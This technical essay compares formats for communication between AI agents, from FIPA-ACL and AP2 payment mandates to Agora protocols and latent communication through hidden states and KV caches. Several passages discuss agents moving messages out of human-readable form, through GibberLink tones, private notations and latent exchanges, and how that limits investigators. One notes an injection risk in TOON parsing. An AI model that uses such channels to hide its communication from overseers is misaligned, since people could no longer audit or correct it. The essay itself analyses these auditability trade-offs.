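Researchers standardised languages for agents long before large language models existed. The best known are the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language (KQML), from the 1990s, and the Agent Communication Language of the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA-ACL), which followed it. Each message begins with a performative, a word for the act that the sender performs, such as asking, telling or requesting. In simplified FIPA-ACL, the seat request might be:

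```
(request
  :sender   assistant
  :receiver airline-agent
  :ontology seat-booking
  :content  "(reserve (flight 150) (row 14) (seat C))")
```

A person can read this about as easily as the JSON version. The difficulty comes from the line that names an ontology, a formal account of the things the agents can discuss and how those things relate. Somebody had to define flights, rows, seats and reservations by hand, and both agents had to use the same definitions. According to Yuan and colleagues, relying on ontologies made the languages rigid, hard to scale and awkward to connect with web services. Neither language was widely used commercially.

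KQML and FIPA-ACL were, on paper, shared and readable languages, so being shared and readable is not enough to make companies adopt a standard. The effort of joining also matters. A present-day model can work out what "Reserve a seat for a passenger who has a booking" means without a formal definition of a passenger, which removes much of the work the older languages required. Their failure therefore supports the premise about shared human language, but only weakly, because companies in the 1990s also had few agents that needed to talk to one another, and companies have little reason to join a network with hardly any members, whatever format it uses.

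### A readable copy beside the data

Hospitals face a closer version of the agents' problem, because one hospital's software has to use records that another company's software created. FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), a standard from the organisation HL7 International, divides health records into units called resources, such as an allergy or a prescription. Most kinds of resource can include a narrative, a summary for human readers, next to the structured data. A simplified allergy record might be:

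```
{"resourceType":"AllergyIntolerance",
 "text":{"status":"generated",
         "div":"<div>Severe allergy to penicillin</div>"},
 "code":{"coding":[{"code":"91936005"}]}}
```

If the receiving system can't process the code in the last line, it can still show a doctor the sentence. FHIR therefore requires any narrative to contain the essential clinical information, so that a doctor who sees nothing else can act on it safely. The status field shows where the text came from. "Generated" means that software produced it entirely from the structured data, while "additional" means that it may contain something the data lacks.

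FHIR's narrative shows that an industry will include human-readable text when a machine may fail to interpret a message and a person has to take over. But the text duplicates some of the information in each record, and the two versions can disagree if software updates only one. FHIR recommends a narrative for most resources but does not always require one.

FHIR is a limited guide to agents for two reasons. First, a language model can often interpret unfamiliar data itself, or write a summary on request, so agents need a ready-made fallback less. Second, United States regulations require certified health-record software to provide a FHIR interface, so its success there is poor evidence that companies would have chosen it without a law.

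### What counts as proof that a customer agreed

Payments between agents are the most direct test, because somebody will eventually dispute a charge. AP2 records a customer's consent in digitally signed documents called mandates. The merchant receives a Checkout Mandate, which covers what the agent may buy, and the companies that handle the money receive a Payment Mandate, which covers how much it may pay.

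The first version of the AP2 protocol kept part of this record in ordinary language. A customer who wanted an agent to shop in her absence signed an Intent Mandate, which could include the agent's understanding of her request. In one of the protocol's samples, the description was "I'd like some cool red shoes in my size" and the fields for merchants and product codes were empty, so only the description identified what to buy.

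Version 0.2, which the payments company Eco dates to April 2026, has no such field. The customer now signs a list of constraints, each of a defined type. If the traveller let her assistant buy an aisle seat for up to $60, the main constraints might be:

```
{"type":"checkout.line_items",
 "items":[{"id":"seat-choice","quantity":1,
   "acceptable_items":[
     {"id":"F150-14C","title":"Aisle seat 14C"},
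     {"id":"F150-14D","title":"Aisle seat 14D"}]}]}

{"type":"payment.amount_range","currency":"USD","min":0,"max":6000}
```

The protocol's stated principles suggest why a free-form description is a poor fit. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires deterministic code, not a language model, to check every mandate. Code can confirm that seat 14C is on the list and that $45 is below the limit, but it can't decide whether a pair of shoes is cool. A merchant must treat a constraint of an unknown type as unmet, so an agent can't send a free-form sentence instead and rely on the merchant's model to interpret it generously.

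Ordinary words remain where the customer has to understand what she signs. Every item must have a title, and every merchant must have a human-readable name. A program called the Trusted Surface, which must not use a language model, shows the customer the mandate's content and gets her approval. One sample in the AP2 documentation includes the text of a confirmation screen, with a table listing one adult Holland Lop rabbit at $150.

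However, the merchant's code compares item identifiers and ignores titles, so it would not catch a title that describes the wrong item. If the assistant paired the identifier of middle seat 14E with the title "Aisle seat", the traveller could approve the mandate and the code would accept the purchase. The signed title would still help her by showing that she had agreed to an aisle seat.

Even the readable fields can be misread. Payment amounts are in cents, so a limit of 6000 means $60, but a reader without the schema could easily take it for $6,000. In AP2's own samples, the price of a pair of trainers appears as 199.0 in the checkout and 19900 in the matching Payment Mandate. One example in the documentation lists a price limit of 100.50, although the documentation's own rule requires a whole number of cents.

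Before sending a mandate, the sender also encodes the JSON shown above in base64, which anyone can decode using public rules, and signs it. To protect privacy, the sender replaces some items with hashes, short codes computed from the original data, and reveals only those items that a recipient needs. The airline might see seat 14C and never learn that 14D was also acceptable. Nobody can turn a properly protected hash back into the item, so an investigator who has the mandate but not the separate disclosures of the original items cannot read those parts. AP2's designers chose this limit deliberately, and they advise companies to store the disclosures with the mandates for use in disputes.

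In a dispute, an investigator checks the signatures, recomputes the hashes and confirms that the mandates match the receipts. The documents then serve as evidence of what the customer and each company saw. They are more exact than a sentence about red shoes, but they leave out the earlier conversation. Perhaps the traveller also asked for a seat away from the toilets, and her assistant left that out of the constraints. She could have noticed the omission before she signed, but the mandate doesn't record her request. The assistant's maker may have a log of the conversation, but AP2 does not require it to keep one.

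## What replaces readable messages when they become expensive?

AP2 keeps messages readable where a customer has to read and sign them. Most messages between agents don't need a customer to read them, so companies have less reason to pay for readable text once traffic is heavy. The web and the securities industry both faced this choice, and both moved much of their traffic from text formats to binary ones.

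### How the web went binary

The web's basic protocol, HTTP, began as text. In version 1.1, a request to the airline's server might be:

```
POST /seats HTTP/1.1
Host: airline.example
Content-Type: application/json
Content-Length: 34

{"flight":150,"row":14,"seat":"C"}
```

An engineer can read an HTTP/1.1 request as it stands, or type one by hand to test the server. But the server has to answer the requests on one connection in order, so a slow reply delays every reply behind it. Browsers worked around these delays by opening several connections to the same site.

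HTTP/2, which the IETF standardised in 2015, removes that queue by splitting each message into binary frames. Every frame starts with nine bytes that give its length, type, flags and the number of the exchange it belongs to, so frames from many replies can share one connection. A companion standard, HPACK, shortens the header lines by numbering the common ones, so that the single byte 83 (in hexadecimal) means that the method is POST.

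Both standards are public, so anyone can write a decoder, and browser developer tools show HTTP/2 headers as ordinary text. But decoding takes more context than it used to, because HPACK lets each side add header lines to a table during a connection and then refer to them by number. An engineer who starts recording partway through a connection may find numbers that were defined before the recording began.

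HTTP/2 carries the body of a message in frames without altering it, so the JSON in the seat request is still text. Methods and status codes also kept their meanings, which lets a gateway translate between the two versions.

The main browsers and many large websites adopted HTTP/2, since they gain the most from sending many files at once. They kept HTTP/1.1 as a fallback, and the IETF issued a revised standard for it in 2022. A browser and a server agree on a version each time they connect, so no company had to wait for the others before switching. The inertia that Farrell and Saloner described is much weaker when those who switch can still communicate with those who haven't. Agents could move away from JSON just as gradually, and A2A's binary option, gRPC, already runs over HTTP/2.

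### What securities traders kept in text

Fidelity Investments and Salomon Brothers devised the Financial Information eXchange (FIX) format in 1992 so that their computers could exchange share orders. In its text form, an order might contain:

```
35=D|55=XYZ|54=1|38=100|40=2|44=150.25
```

The vertical bars stand for an invisible separator. The labels are numbers, so a newcomer needs the public FIX dictionary to see that this is a new order (35=D) to buy (54=1) 100 shares of XYZ at 150.25 or less. With the dictionary, a person can read the message, though less easily than JSON with English labels.

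Parsing text takes time because the program has to find each separator and convert digits into numbers. This delay matters to traders who compete over microseconds, so the FIX Trading Community, the industry body that maintains the format, also published binary encodings. Its Simple Binary Encoding stores each value at a fixed position, in the form a processor uses, so a program can read the price without reading what comes before it.

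CME Group, which runs large futures exchanges, uses this encoding for the prices it broadcasts and the orders it receives. Nasdaq moved further from the common format by designing its own binary protocols. Investment managers still commonly send orders to their brokers as text, since a few milliseconds make little difference to them.

Both exchanges publish what a trading firm needs to decode their messages. They have to, because an exchange earns its money from the many firms that connect to it. Two companies with a private link would not have this reason to publish. Trading is also imperfect evidence of what a market does without a law, because regulators require firms to keep records of their orders.

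Heavy traffic led the web and the exchanges to stop sending messages as text, but both adopted formats that outsiders can still decode into text. Neither is a precedent for replacing text with hidden states.

### How Agora's agents stop using their models

Binary formats save bytes and microseconds, but agents would save more by running a language model less often to write and read messages. *A Scalable Communication Protocol for Networks of Large Language Models* (Marro, La Malfa and colleagues, 2024) presents Agora, a system in which agents use the model less as they communicate more with one another.

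They demonstrated it with two agents. "Alice", which ran on the model Llama 3 405B, managed bookings for guided tours in London. "Bob", which ran on GPT-4o, supplied weather forecasts. Their messages changed in five steps:

1. Alice asks in English for the forecast for London on a certain date. Bob's model reads the question, queries a database and writes an answer in English.
2. As the cost of these exchanges mounts, Alice checks whether Bob already supports a suitable protocol. Bob does not, so Alice proposes one, again in English.
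3. The two agree on a protocol document, a plain-text description of the messages. A request will contain a location and a date. A reply will contain the temperature in degrees Celsius, the precipitation in millimetres and one of four words for the weather.
4. Each agent's model writes a routine, a short program that handles its own side of the exchange.
5. Alice now labels each request with the document's hash. Bob's software uses the hash to find the right routine, and neither model has to run.

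If a routine fails, the agents go back to English. In Agora's format, the traveller's seat request might look like this once her assistant and the airline had agreed on a document:

```
{"protocolHash":"9f2c...",
 "protocolSources":["urn:example:seat-request"],
 "body":"{\"flight\":150,\"row\":14,\"seat\":\"C\"}"}
```

For a message in ordinary language, the hash is null and the list of sources is empty. Otherwise the sender has to say where the receiver can get the document. The receiver downloads it, recomputes the hash and keeps a copy if the two hashes match. An investigator could use the same check to confirm which rules applied to an old message. The check is weaker than it should be because Agora uses SHA-1. Researchers showed in 2017 that two different files can have the same SHA-1 hash.

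Alice and Bob's negotiated messages stayed easy to read. A typical request was `{"location": "London, UK", "date": "2024-09-27"}`. Alice had suggested JSON at the start and asked for something simple and unambiguous. Once a routine handles the messages, short, cryptic labels offer little benefit because ordinary code processes long labels almost as efficiently. Agora accepts any string as the body, so two agents could agree on a dense code. Anyone with the document that defines the code could still decode the messages, but the agents choose where to keep these documents. If a company deleted one or kept it private, outsiders might not be able to interpret the messages that relied on it.

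### What Agora saved

Negotiating the weather protocol and writing both routines cost $0.043 in model fees, while an exchange in natural language cost $0.020 on average. Assuming that running a routine is free, the protocol has saved more than its initial cost by the third use, when savings reach $0.060.

This is a building cost of four cents in the break-even inequality for private channels. Repairs may cost nothing, because the document doesn't depend on any particular model. Marro and colleagues point out that if Bob became unavailable, Alice could use the same document with another weather agent built on a different model.

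Another test used a network of 100 agents, in which 85 assistants sent requests to 15 servers for services such as hotel rooms, taxis and meals. GPT-4o ran 38 of the agents, Llama 3 405B ran 32 and Gemini 1.5 Pro ran 30. An assistant looked for an existing protocol after three exchanges of the same kind with a server and negotiated a new one after five. Three databases shared protocol documents, so agents could use rules that others had worked out.

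The network handled 1,000 requests for $7.67. The same requests cost $36.23 when the agents used natural language throughout, or nearly five times as much. The rounded shares that Marro and colleagues give for each activity divide Agora's cost roughly as follows:

| Activity | Share of cost | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in natural language | 54% | $4.14 |
| Checking whether an existing protocol fits | 22% | $1.69 |
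| Writing routines | 17% | $1.30 |
| Negotiating protocols | 6% | $0.46 |

Agents spent almost four times as much on checking existing protocols as on negotiating new ones. A network may therefore end up with many overlapping protocols, because pairs of agents find it easier to make a new one than to look for an old one. Similar protocols did emerge independently in the demo, partly because the designers had kept some agents apart. The agents could still work together because the sender chose which of the available protocols to use.

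This is an early result, from models released in 2024. Every request needed only one round of communication, and many of the tools were mock-ups that didn't book anything. By design, some assistants sent far more requests than others, which gave them more chances to reuse a protocol. The comparison covers costs, not how often a routine returned a wrong answer that a model would have noticed.

### Later tests of negotiated formats

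Later researchers have tested related designs rather than repeating the two demos. *ProtocolBench* (2025) compared Agora with A2A and two other protocols. In one scenario, four agents planned a task, extracted information, summarised it and judged the result. A2A averaged 9.29 and Agora 6.27 on the benchmark's measure of success. These scores are little evidence for or against Agora's main claim, which is about savings on messages that agents repeat many times.

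Lee (2026), in *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays*, studied agents from different organisations that negotiate a shorter notation. Neither side could install code on the other's system, so a model still had to read every message. The agents bargained over a purchase with five terms, including the unit price and the length of the contract. In the main test, one agent ran on OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano and the other on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

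The agents agreed on a notation in 121 of 135 conversations but reached a deal in only 9. The notation may not have caused the failures, because agents that used English throughout reached a deal in just 1 of 118. The conversations in which agents negotiated a notation cost about half as much as the English ones, but mainly because they ended sooner, usually in deadlock.

Lee therefore calculated each party's break-even conversation length by dividing what it spends on negotiating by what it saves per turn. This leaves out the cost of repairing messages that break the agreed rules. The results ranged from 20 to 70 turns, depending on the party and on how much earlier text the vendors' systems could reuse at a discount. The English conversations averaged 17.6 turns.

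Agora cut total costs by nearly four-fifths, which Lee attributes mainly to routines that took over repeated work from models. Shortening messages that a model still has to read saves much less. A turn in compressed notation cost only 5 or 6 per cent less than one in English.

The two companies may also disagree about whether a notation saves anything. Each vendor's model divides text into tokens differently, so the same string costs one side more than the other. Across 198 pairs of messages with matching content, compressed notation increased the number of tokens by 5.6 per cent for Anthropic's model and reduced it by 9.5 per cent for DeepSeek's. In conversations between Anthropic's Claude Haiku and Alibaba's Qwen Flash, the Claude side paid about 20 per cent less and the Qwen side saved almost nothing. When most of the earlier text was billed at a discount, the Qwen side paid 7 per cent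 more than it would have in English. The company on that side would have no reason to accept the notation unless the other company compensated it. A single owner cares about the total cost, so this problem arises only between companies, where it gives English and JSON some protection.

None of the schemas the agents agreed on matched the one Lee had prepared. A person reading these conversations would need the schema for each one, but the agents had written it out during the negotiation, so a complete log would contain it.

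Some agent networks plan to store such agreements for reuse. The *Agent Network Protocol Technical White Paper* (2025) describes a design much like Agora's, in which agents negotiate in natural language and then generate code. It says negotiating before every exchange would be enormously expensive, so agents should save the results. According to the paper, it is still an open question how to give agents an incentive to share those results. The answer also affects outsiders, who could use a published agreement to decode the messages.

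### Shorter notations for structured data

Another way to cut costs is to write the same data in fewer tokens. JSON repeats every label for every item, as in this list of free seats:

```
{"seats":[{"row":14,"seat":"C","price":45},{"row":14,"seat":"D","price":45},{"row":15,"seat":"C","price":40}]}
```

Token-Oriented Object Notation (TOON) gives the labels once and then lists the values:

```
seats[3]{row,seat,price}:
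  14,C,45
  14,D,45
  15,C,40
```

The JSON version has 110 characters and the TOON version has 55, though the saving in tokens may differ. A person can read the TOON version at least as easily as the JSON. A rival notation, Token Reduced Object Notation (TRON), defines a repeated structure once and then refers to it by name.

*Notation Matters* (Kutschka and Geiger, 2026) tested TOON and TRON inside working agents, using four sets of tasks and four medium-sized open models, one of them with reasoning both on and off. When the models read tool descriptions and results in the new notations but still wrote their calls in JSON, TOON saved between 2 and 18 per cent of tokens and TRON between 0 and 27 per cent. Accuracy usually fell, by as much as 9 percentage points with TOON and 14 with TRON, although one model did slightly better with TRON.

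The results were worse when the models also had to write their calls in the new notations. A model that made a formatting mistake had to try again, and the extra round could cancel out the tokens saved. One model used 8 to 11 per cent more tokens than with JSON. Most models also failed almost completely at tasks that required several calls at once. Kutschka and Geiger suggest that the models had learned to call tools mainly in JSON and had seen too little of the alternatives. If they are right, developers could solve much of this problem by training models on a compact notation, and larger models may already do better.

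Explaining a compact format to a model also uses tokens. *Token-Oriented Object Notation vs JSON* (2026) found that these instructions often reduced TOON's token savings in short exchanges. It also found that plain JSON gave the most accurate output.

So far, these notations have changed what models read more than what companies send one another. In Kutschka and Geiger's tests, the agent's software converted each call back into JSON before it reached the tool, because MCP and the model vendors' interfaces require JSON. The airline would therefore receive the same message whatever notation the assistant's model used. The assistant's maker can save tokens without asking the airline to change anything, which weakens the case for replacing the shared format.

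Removing punctuation can also create a security problem. Kutschka and Geiger cite Alshaer's finding that an attacker can write text that a TOON reader mistakes for new fields, because the notation has no explicit markers around untrusted content. A company that accepts messages from strangers has good reason to want those markers.

### Calling tools from code

Agents use many of their tokens reading data they don't need. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives the example of a manager who asks which team members overspent their travel budget. With ordinary tool calls, the model fetches a list of 20 people and then requests each person's expenses. It has to read more than 2,000 items and add them up itself.

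The alternative is for the model to write a short program. The program calls the same tools, adds up the expenses, compares each total with the budget and gives the model only the names and figures of those who overspent. For the traveller, the central part might be:

```
for flight in flights:
    for s in get_free_seats(flight):
        if s["type"] == "aisle" and s["price"] <= 60:
            options.append(s)
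```

In Anthropic's own tests on complex research tasks, this method reduced average use from 43,588 tokens to 27,297, or by 37 per cent. An earlier Anthropic post gives an illustration with a much larger reduction, from 150,000 tokens to 2,000, but describes no test. Most of that saving comes from loading only the tool descriptions the agent needs.

Other researchers have also found gains from letting agents write code, though not for every model. In *I-PTC* (2026), agents solved 59 to 80 per cent of 240 tasks when they could write code and 10 to 19 per cent with direct tool calls. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) found that newer models were generally at least as accurate with code as with JSON calls. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4 mini did worse with code because they wrote the characters `\n` instead of starting a new line, so their programs would not run.

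Writing code reduces what the model reads, but it can increase the number of messages that reach other companies. In *I-PTC*'s tests, GPT-5.4 made about 31 calls per task with direct tool use and 83 with code, partly because agents limited to direct calls often gave up early. The tools still receive labelled requests, so the airline's log would be longer but just as readable.

On the assistant's side, the program shows exactly which rule the agent applied, such as a limit of $60. A programmer can run the program again, but the traveller might not be able to follow it. The model's own log no longer contains the seats that the program rejected, so an investigator who wants to know why 14C never appeared would need the logs of the individual calls.

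Letting a model run programs saves tokens and time but also gives attackers more openings, according to research by Felendler and colleagues cited in *Beyond Plain MCP* (2026). *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026) compared this method with giving an agent a command line, where it can run almost any program. The command line produced better results at lower cost, but the study suggests it only where a company can isolate the agent. Where security or compliance rules apply, it suggests code restricted to approved tools. An airline, for example, is unlikely to give a stranger's assistant a command line on its own computers. The cheapest method is therefore mostly used inside companies, while outsiders have to use the published tools and their labels.

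All these methods reduce how much text a model handles, but each remaining token costs as much as before. Latent communication is meant to reduce that remaining cost, so there is still a reason to try it even after savings from code and shorter notations.

### When voice agents stop speaking

GibberLink, a demonstration from February 2025, replaced spoken English with sounds that people can't understand. Boris Starkov and Anton Pidkuiko built it at a hackathon held by ElevenLabs, a company that makes synthetic voices. In the demonstration, one voice agent calls a hotel for a customer planning a wedding, and another answers for the hotel. Once it is clear that both are AI systems, they switch to rapid chirps.

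The chirps come from ggwave, an open-source program that sends data through sound. It splits a message into groups of four bits and plays a particular tone for each group. The receiving program identifies the tones, corrects errors and recovers the original text. In the demonstration, that text was ordinary English and appeared on both devices' screens.

A person in the room can't follow the conversation, but anyone who records it clearly can decode it with the same free program. The tones are decodable, like the binary form of the seat request, and no more secret than speech. Videos of the demonstration spread widely as a mistaken example of machines using a private language.

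The tones are not much faster than talking. Ggwave sends roughly 8 to 16 bytes a second, so the 38 characters of "Please reserve seat 14C on flight 150." would take about 2.4 to 4.8 seconds. The agents save mainly by not having to generate and recognise speech, and they are less likely to mishear a seat number. If both companies have a data connection, they can save more by hanging up and sending the request through A2A. Tones make sense only when a telephone line is the only connection the two systems share, and in that case people lose the ability to listen in and interrupt when something goes wrong.

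### Structure also prevents errors

There are reasons besides cost to move away from free-form English. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) recommend in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that agents fill in a fixed schema when handing work to one another. They wrote the report at Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, for the Australian government's industry department, but it does not commit the government to any policy.

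In one example, a contractor asks a company chatbot for a flight to Sydney and a hotel near a conference. The chatbot passes the request to a booking agent in an accurate English sentence that doesn't mention the departure airport or the class of travel. The booking agent assumes that the traveller is an executive based at head office. Because nothing in the request contradicts this assumption, it books a business-class seat from the wrong airport.

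With a schema, the chatbot's message would include fields for the departure airport and the cabin class. The chatbot has neither detail, so it would leave both fields empty. The booking agent would then request the missing details before buying anything.

Reid and colleagues consider this one of the most valuable technical precautions a company can take. Free text gives an agent more ways to make an error that looks valid, and the next agent may accept the error and build on it. They cite a study in which roughly one in three failures of multi-agent systems came from poor coordination between agents, such as withholding information or failing to ask for clarification. Free text can also leak confidential details, whereas a schema limits what an agent can pass on. A schema also makes the handoff a convenient place to attach logs and automatic checks.

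The recommendation is introduced for agents that one organisation controls, where nobody else has to agree to the schema. The same failures are expected between organisations, where the case for a schema is at least as strong because the booking agent may know even less about the person it serves.

A schema does not catch every mistake. If the assistant enters row 41 instead of row 14, the request still looks valid because every field is filled. An English sentence might have mentioned that the traveller wanted to sit near the front, which would have given the airline's agent a reason to question the row. A company can keep some of this protection by adding a field for a short explanation in words. Reid and colleagues also recommend logging both the message each agent received and what it inferred from it, which would help an investigator find where 14 became 41.

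## What do agents gain by exchanging internal states instead of text?

Agents that use schemas, shorter notations or generated code still exchange text. Latent communication replaces that text with a model's internal numbers. In experiments, this has made groups of agents several times faster, mainly because they no longer write out their messages. The gains in accuracy over text are much smaller, and most of the evidence comes from copies of the same small model answering test questions.

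### What the sender exposes and how the receiver uses it

Liu compares eighteen works available by mid-July 2026. They differ in what the sender exposes, how the software aligns it with the receiver's model, and how the receiver takes it in.

The simplest thing to send is an embedding, the list of numbers that a model looks up for a token before its first layer. Suppose the assistant's model gives seat letter C a probability of 0.55 and D 0.45. In text it has to pick one, but a method called CIPHER sends a blend of the two embeddings, weighted by probability. If the embedding for C were (2, 0) and D's were (0, 4), the message would be (1.1, 1.8), which preserves the near-tie.

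A hidden state contains more than the token alone, because the model's layers have already combined the token with its context. One method sends a single hidden state from the middle of the model, such as layer 16 of 32. A KV cache is larger still and lets the receiver attend to any part of what the sender processed.

Two copies of the same model represent information in the same way, so they need little or no alignment. Extra training may shift one copy's internal states, but a small trained network can convert between the two. Alignment is harder between models from different vendors, because lists of numbers of the same length can still mean different things. The software also has to match up layers. Some methods feed the sender's last layer into the receiver's first, while others connect each layer to its counterpart. Keys also depend on a token's position, so the software must correct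 them if the receiver puts the same content somewhere else.

The receiver can treat the numbers as embeddings of extra words in its prompt, add them to its own hidden states, or place the sender's cache in front of its own.

### A handover between two copies of one model

Suppose the assistant's maker divides the work between a planner, which talks to the traveller, and a booker, which deals with airlines. Both run on Qwen3 8B, a model from Alibaba that anyone can download. Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, designed a method called LatentMAS for agents like these. The handover would go as follows:

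1. The planner's model processes a conversation of 2,000 tokens. At each of its 36 layers, the cache now holds one key and one value per token, each a list of 1,024 numbers.
2. The planner works on the request without writing anything. Where the model would normally pick a token, the software takes the hidden state from the last layer, converts it and feeds it back in as the next input. After 40 of these latent steps, the cache has 2,040 entries at every layer.
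3. The software copies the cache and places it in front of the booker's own, layer by layer.
4. The booker's model processes its instructions, starting at position 2,041. Each new token can draw on the earlier entries as though the booker had processed the conversation itself.
5. The booker writes its output in text, because it is the last agent in the chain.

The conversion in step 2 is necessary because a model's last layer and its input use numbers differently. LatentMAS multiplies the hidden state *h* by a matrix *W*ₐ to get the next input *e*:

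*e* = *h* *W*ₐ, where *W*ₐ ≈ *W*ₒᵤₜ⁺ *W*ᵢₙ

The model uses *W*ₒᵤₜ to turn a hidden state into a score for each word in its vocabulary, and *W*ᵢₙ holds the embeddings of those words. The plus sign marks a pseudo-inverse, which reverses the scoring step as nearly as possible. The software computes *W*ₐ once from the model's existing weights, so the conversion requires no training. On three tests, it raised accuracy by 2.3 to 5.3 per cent.

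The planner's message is a cache of about 301 megabytes, whereas a written summary of 300 tokens would take up one or two kilobytes. Each position in the cache takes up 36 layers × 2 lists × 1,024 numbers × 2 bytes, or 144 KiB. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack* (Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figure for this model.

Liu gives a condition for when a transfer like this saves time:

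time saved > setup time + *S*/*B* + alignment time + insertion time

*S* is the size of the message and *B* is the speed of the connection. If the model takes 50 steps a second, whether writing tokens or taking latent steps, the summary would take 6 seconds to write and the 40 latent steps would take 0.8 seconds. The handover therefore saves about 5.2 seconds, before counting transfer time. The cache arrives in under a millisecond over the 450-gigabyte-a-second link between chips in the same machine that Rossi and colleagues used in their tests. Over a 300-megabit-a-second Wi-Fi connection it takes 8 seconds, which is longer than the time saved, so text would be faster.

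The time saved depends as much on the length of the message as on the connection. At the same speed, an agent writes the ten-token seat request in a fifth of a second, so replacing it with numbers could save almost no time. Rossi and colleagues expect the largest savings when agents return long reports that other work must wait for, for example after exploring a large body of code. An agent that spends most of its time running tests and then sends a short message saves much less.

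### How much a list of numbers can carry

A token from a vocabulary of *V* entries can carry at most log₂ *V* bits (about 15 to 17), so a message of *n* tokens can carry at most *n* × log₂ *V* bits. A hidden state of *d* numbers, each stored in *b* bits, has a raw capacity of *d* × *b* bits.

Liu says a hidden state holds more than 40,000 bits, assuming a list of at least 4,096 numbers stored in 32 bits each. But 4,096 × 32 is 131,072, more than three times that figure. About 40,000 bits would fit a smaller model, with 2,560 numbers of 16 bits each. Under an assumption about how models represent concepts, Zou and colleagues calculate that one latent step in Qwen3 8B, which uses 4,096 numbers, can express as much as 377 tokens of text. At 17 bits a token, that is about 6,400 bits. Estimates for a list of 4,096 numbers thus differ by a factor of about twenty, depending on whether one counts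 the bits used to store it or the text it can express.

None of these figures measures useful information. A list of 4,096 random numbers has the same raw capacity as a hidden state but contains nothing the receiver can use. The task also limits how much information is worth sending. Choosing one seat on an aircraft with 180 seats takes fewer than 8 bits, about half of what a single token can carry.

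The planner's cache holds far less information than its 301 megabytes could. The conversation's 2,000 tokens and the model's weights fully determine the first 2,000 entries. The latent steps involve no random choices, so the same conversation and the planner's instructions determine them too. A second copy of the model could therefore rebuild the whole cache from a few kilobytes of text, and sending it mostly saves the booker computation. The cache does carry more than a short summary, which may leave out something the booker later needs, but the planner could also avoid that loss by forwarding the conversation.

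Sending less can even improve accuracy. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration*, had agents send the cache from only one layer. They used 350 sample questions to find the layer that kept the receiver's behaviour closest to its behaviour with the full cache. Messages became 28 to 36 times smaller, and accuracy rose by up to 23.3 percentage points compared with sending every layer. The planner's message would shrink to about 8.4 megabytes and cross the Wi-Fi connection in roughly 0.2 seconds. Message size may therefore be a temporary obstacle to latent communication.

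### What LatentMAS gained over text

Zou and colleagues tested LatentMAS on nine sets of questions in maths, science, common sense and programming. They used three sizes of Qwen3 and two Llama 3 models, ranging from 3 to 14 billion parameters. In one arrangement, a planner, a critic, a refiner and a solver worked in sequence. In the other, specialists in code, maths and science worked separately and a fourth agent combined their results. All the agents in a group ran on the same model, and only the last one wrote text.

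The paper compares LatentMAS with the same groups of agents communicating in text and with a single model working alone. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3 8B with the agents working in sequence.

| Test | Single model | Text agents | LatentMAS | Time with text | Time with LatentMAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School maths (GSM8K) | 81.1% | 92.3% | 93.8% | 1,739 s | 543 s |
| Medical questions (MedQA) | 53.0% | 75.0% | 75.3% | 1,923 s | 928 s |
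| Short programs (MBPP+) | 64.8% | 69.5% | 74.6% | 3,628 s | 1,275 s |
| Advanced science (GPQA-Diamond) | 39.9% | 43.4% | 45.5% | 5,771 s | 854 s |
| Competition maths (AIME 2024) | 50.0% | 53.3% | 56.7% | 2,808 s | 688 s |

LatentMAS was about four times as fast as the text agents on average and produced 71 to 84 per cent fewer tokens. The paper's main accuracy gain, 14.6 per cent, is over a single model, so much of it comes from using four agents. The average gain over text agents was 2.8 per cent when the agents worked in sequence and 4.6 per cent when they worked as specialists. Some of the differences on individual tests are tiny. The improvement on AIME 2024, in the last row, is one more correct answer out of 30. The single model was faster than LatentMAS on all five tests in the table.

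The text agents were slow because each passed its full reasoning to the next. On the science questions, they wrote nearly 18,000 tokens per question between them. Agents told to send short summaries would have finished sooner, perhaps with lower accuracy, so the fourfold gain is relative to agents that write at length.

The tests found a much smaller gain than the theory predicted. If a latent step carried as much information as 377 tokens, agents that exchanged latent steps should have been much better informed than agents limited to text. In the tests, accuracy rose until the agents took about 40 to 80 latent steps, then levelled off or fell. Text may lose much of the information inside a model, but little of that loss seems to have mattered for answering the test questions.

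### When several agents read long documents

Full caches can use up the receiving agent's context when the sending agents read different documents. Rossi and colleagues gave three agents separate sets of Wikipedia pages, with at least 40,000 tokens each, and had a fourth answer a question from their messages. One question asked for the highest elevation in each of the five largest US states. With Qwen3 8B, three full caches left the fourth agent too little room in its context to write an answer on any task.

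The CacheBack method uses the receiving agent's question to select what the other agents send. It measures how strongly the words of the question draw on each position in the sender's cache and keeps the highest-scoring positions. When the Qwen3 agents kept a quarter of the positions, they answered 55.3 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 40.7 per cent for agents that wrote reports. The median time fell from 612 seconds to 192, with 50 tasks running at once on eight chips.

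Much of a CacheBack message could still be readable. Most of the selected positions correspond to words in the source documents, so the sender can transmit them as token numbers, which anyone with the model's public vocabulary can turn back into text. Only the entries from latent steps have no corresponding words. Rossi and colleagues found that token numbers made messages 75 times smaller than the lists of numbers they used in their main tests, but this saved almost no time on a fast link. Part of CacheBack's advantage may come from quoting the sources instead of summarising them, which agents could also do in text.

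### What Interlat gained over text

Du, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space*, sent hidden states instead of caches. In their system, Interlat, one agent writes a plan and the software saves the last-layer hidden state for every token. A small trained network adapts this sequence, and the second agent receives it between two marker tokens and then carries out the task. Liu's survey incorrectly says that Interlat sends only the last token's state.

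The receiving model has to learn to use these messages. Du and colleagues simultaneously trained it to give correct outputs, to behave differently when it received a message from the wrong task, and to stay close to what it would have done with the written plan. They began with a mixture of ordinary words and hidden states because training on hidden states alone was unstable. The model did not distinguish between right and wrong messages for about the first 2,000 training steps, then learned to do so quite suddenly.

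Their main test was ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores in which an agent has 20 moves to finish each task. These are the success rates for Qwen2.5 7B, on kinds of task it had seen in training and on unseen ones:

| What the acting agent had | Seen tasks | Unseen tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states from the right task | 70.5% | 65.4% |
| Training on full written plans | 67.1% | 64.9% |
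| The written plan in place of hidden states | 64.3% | 62.4% |
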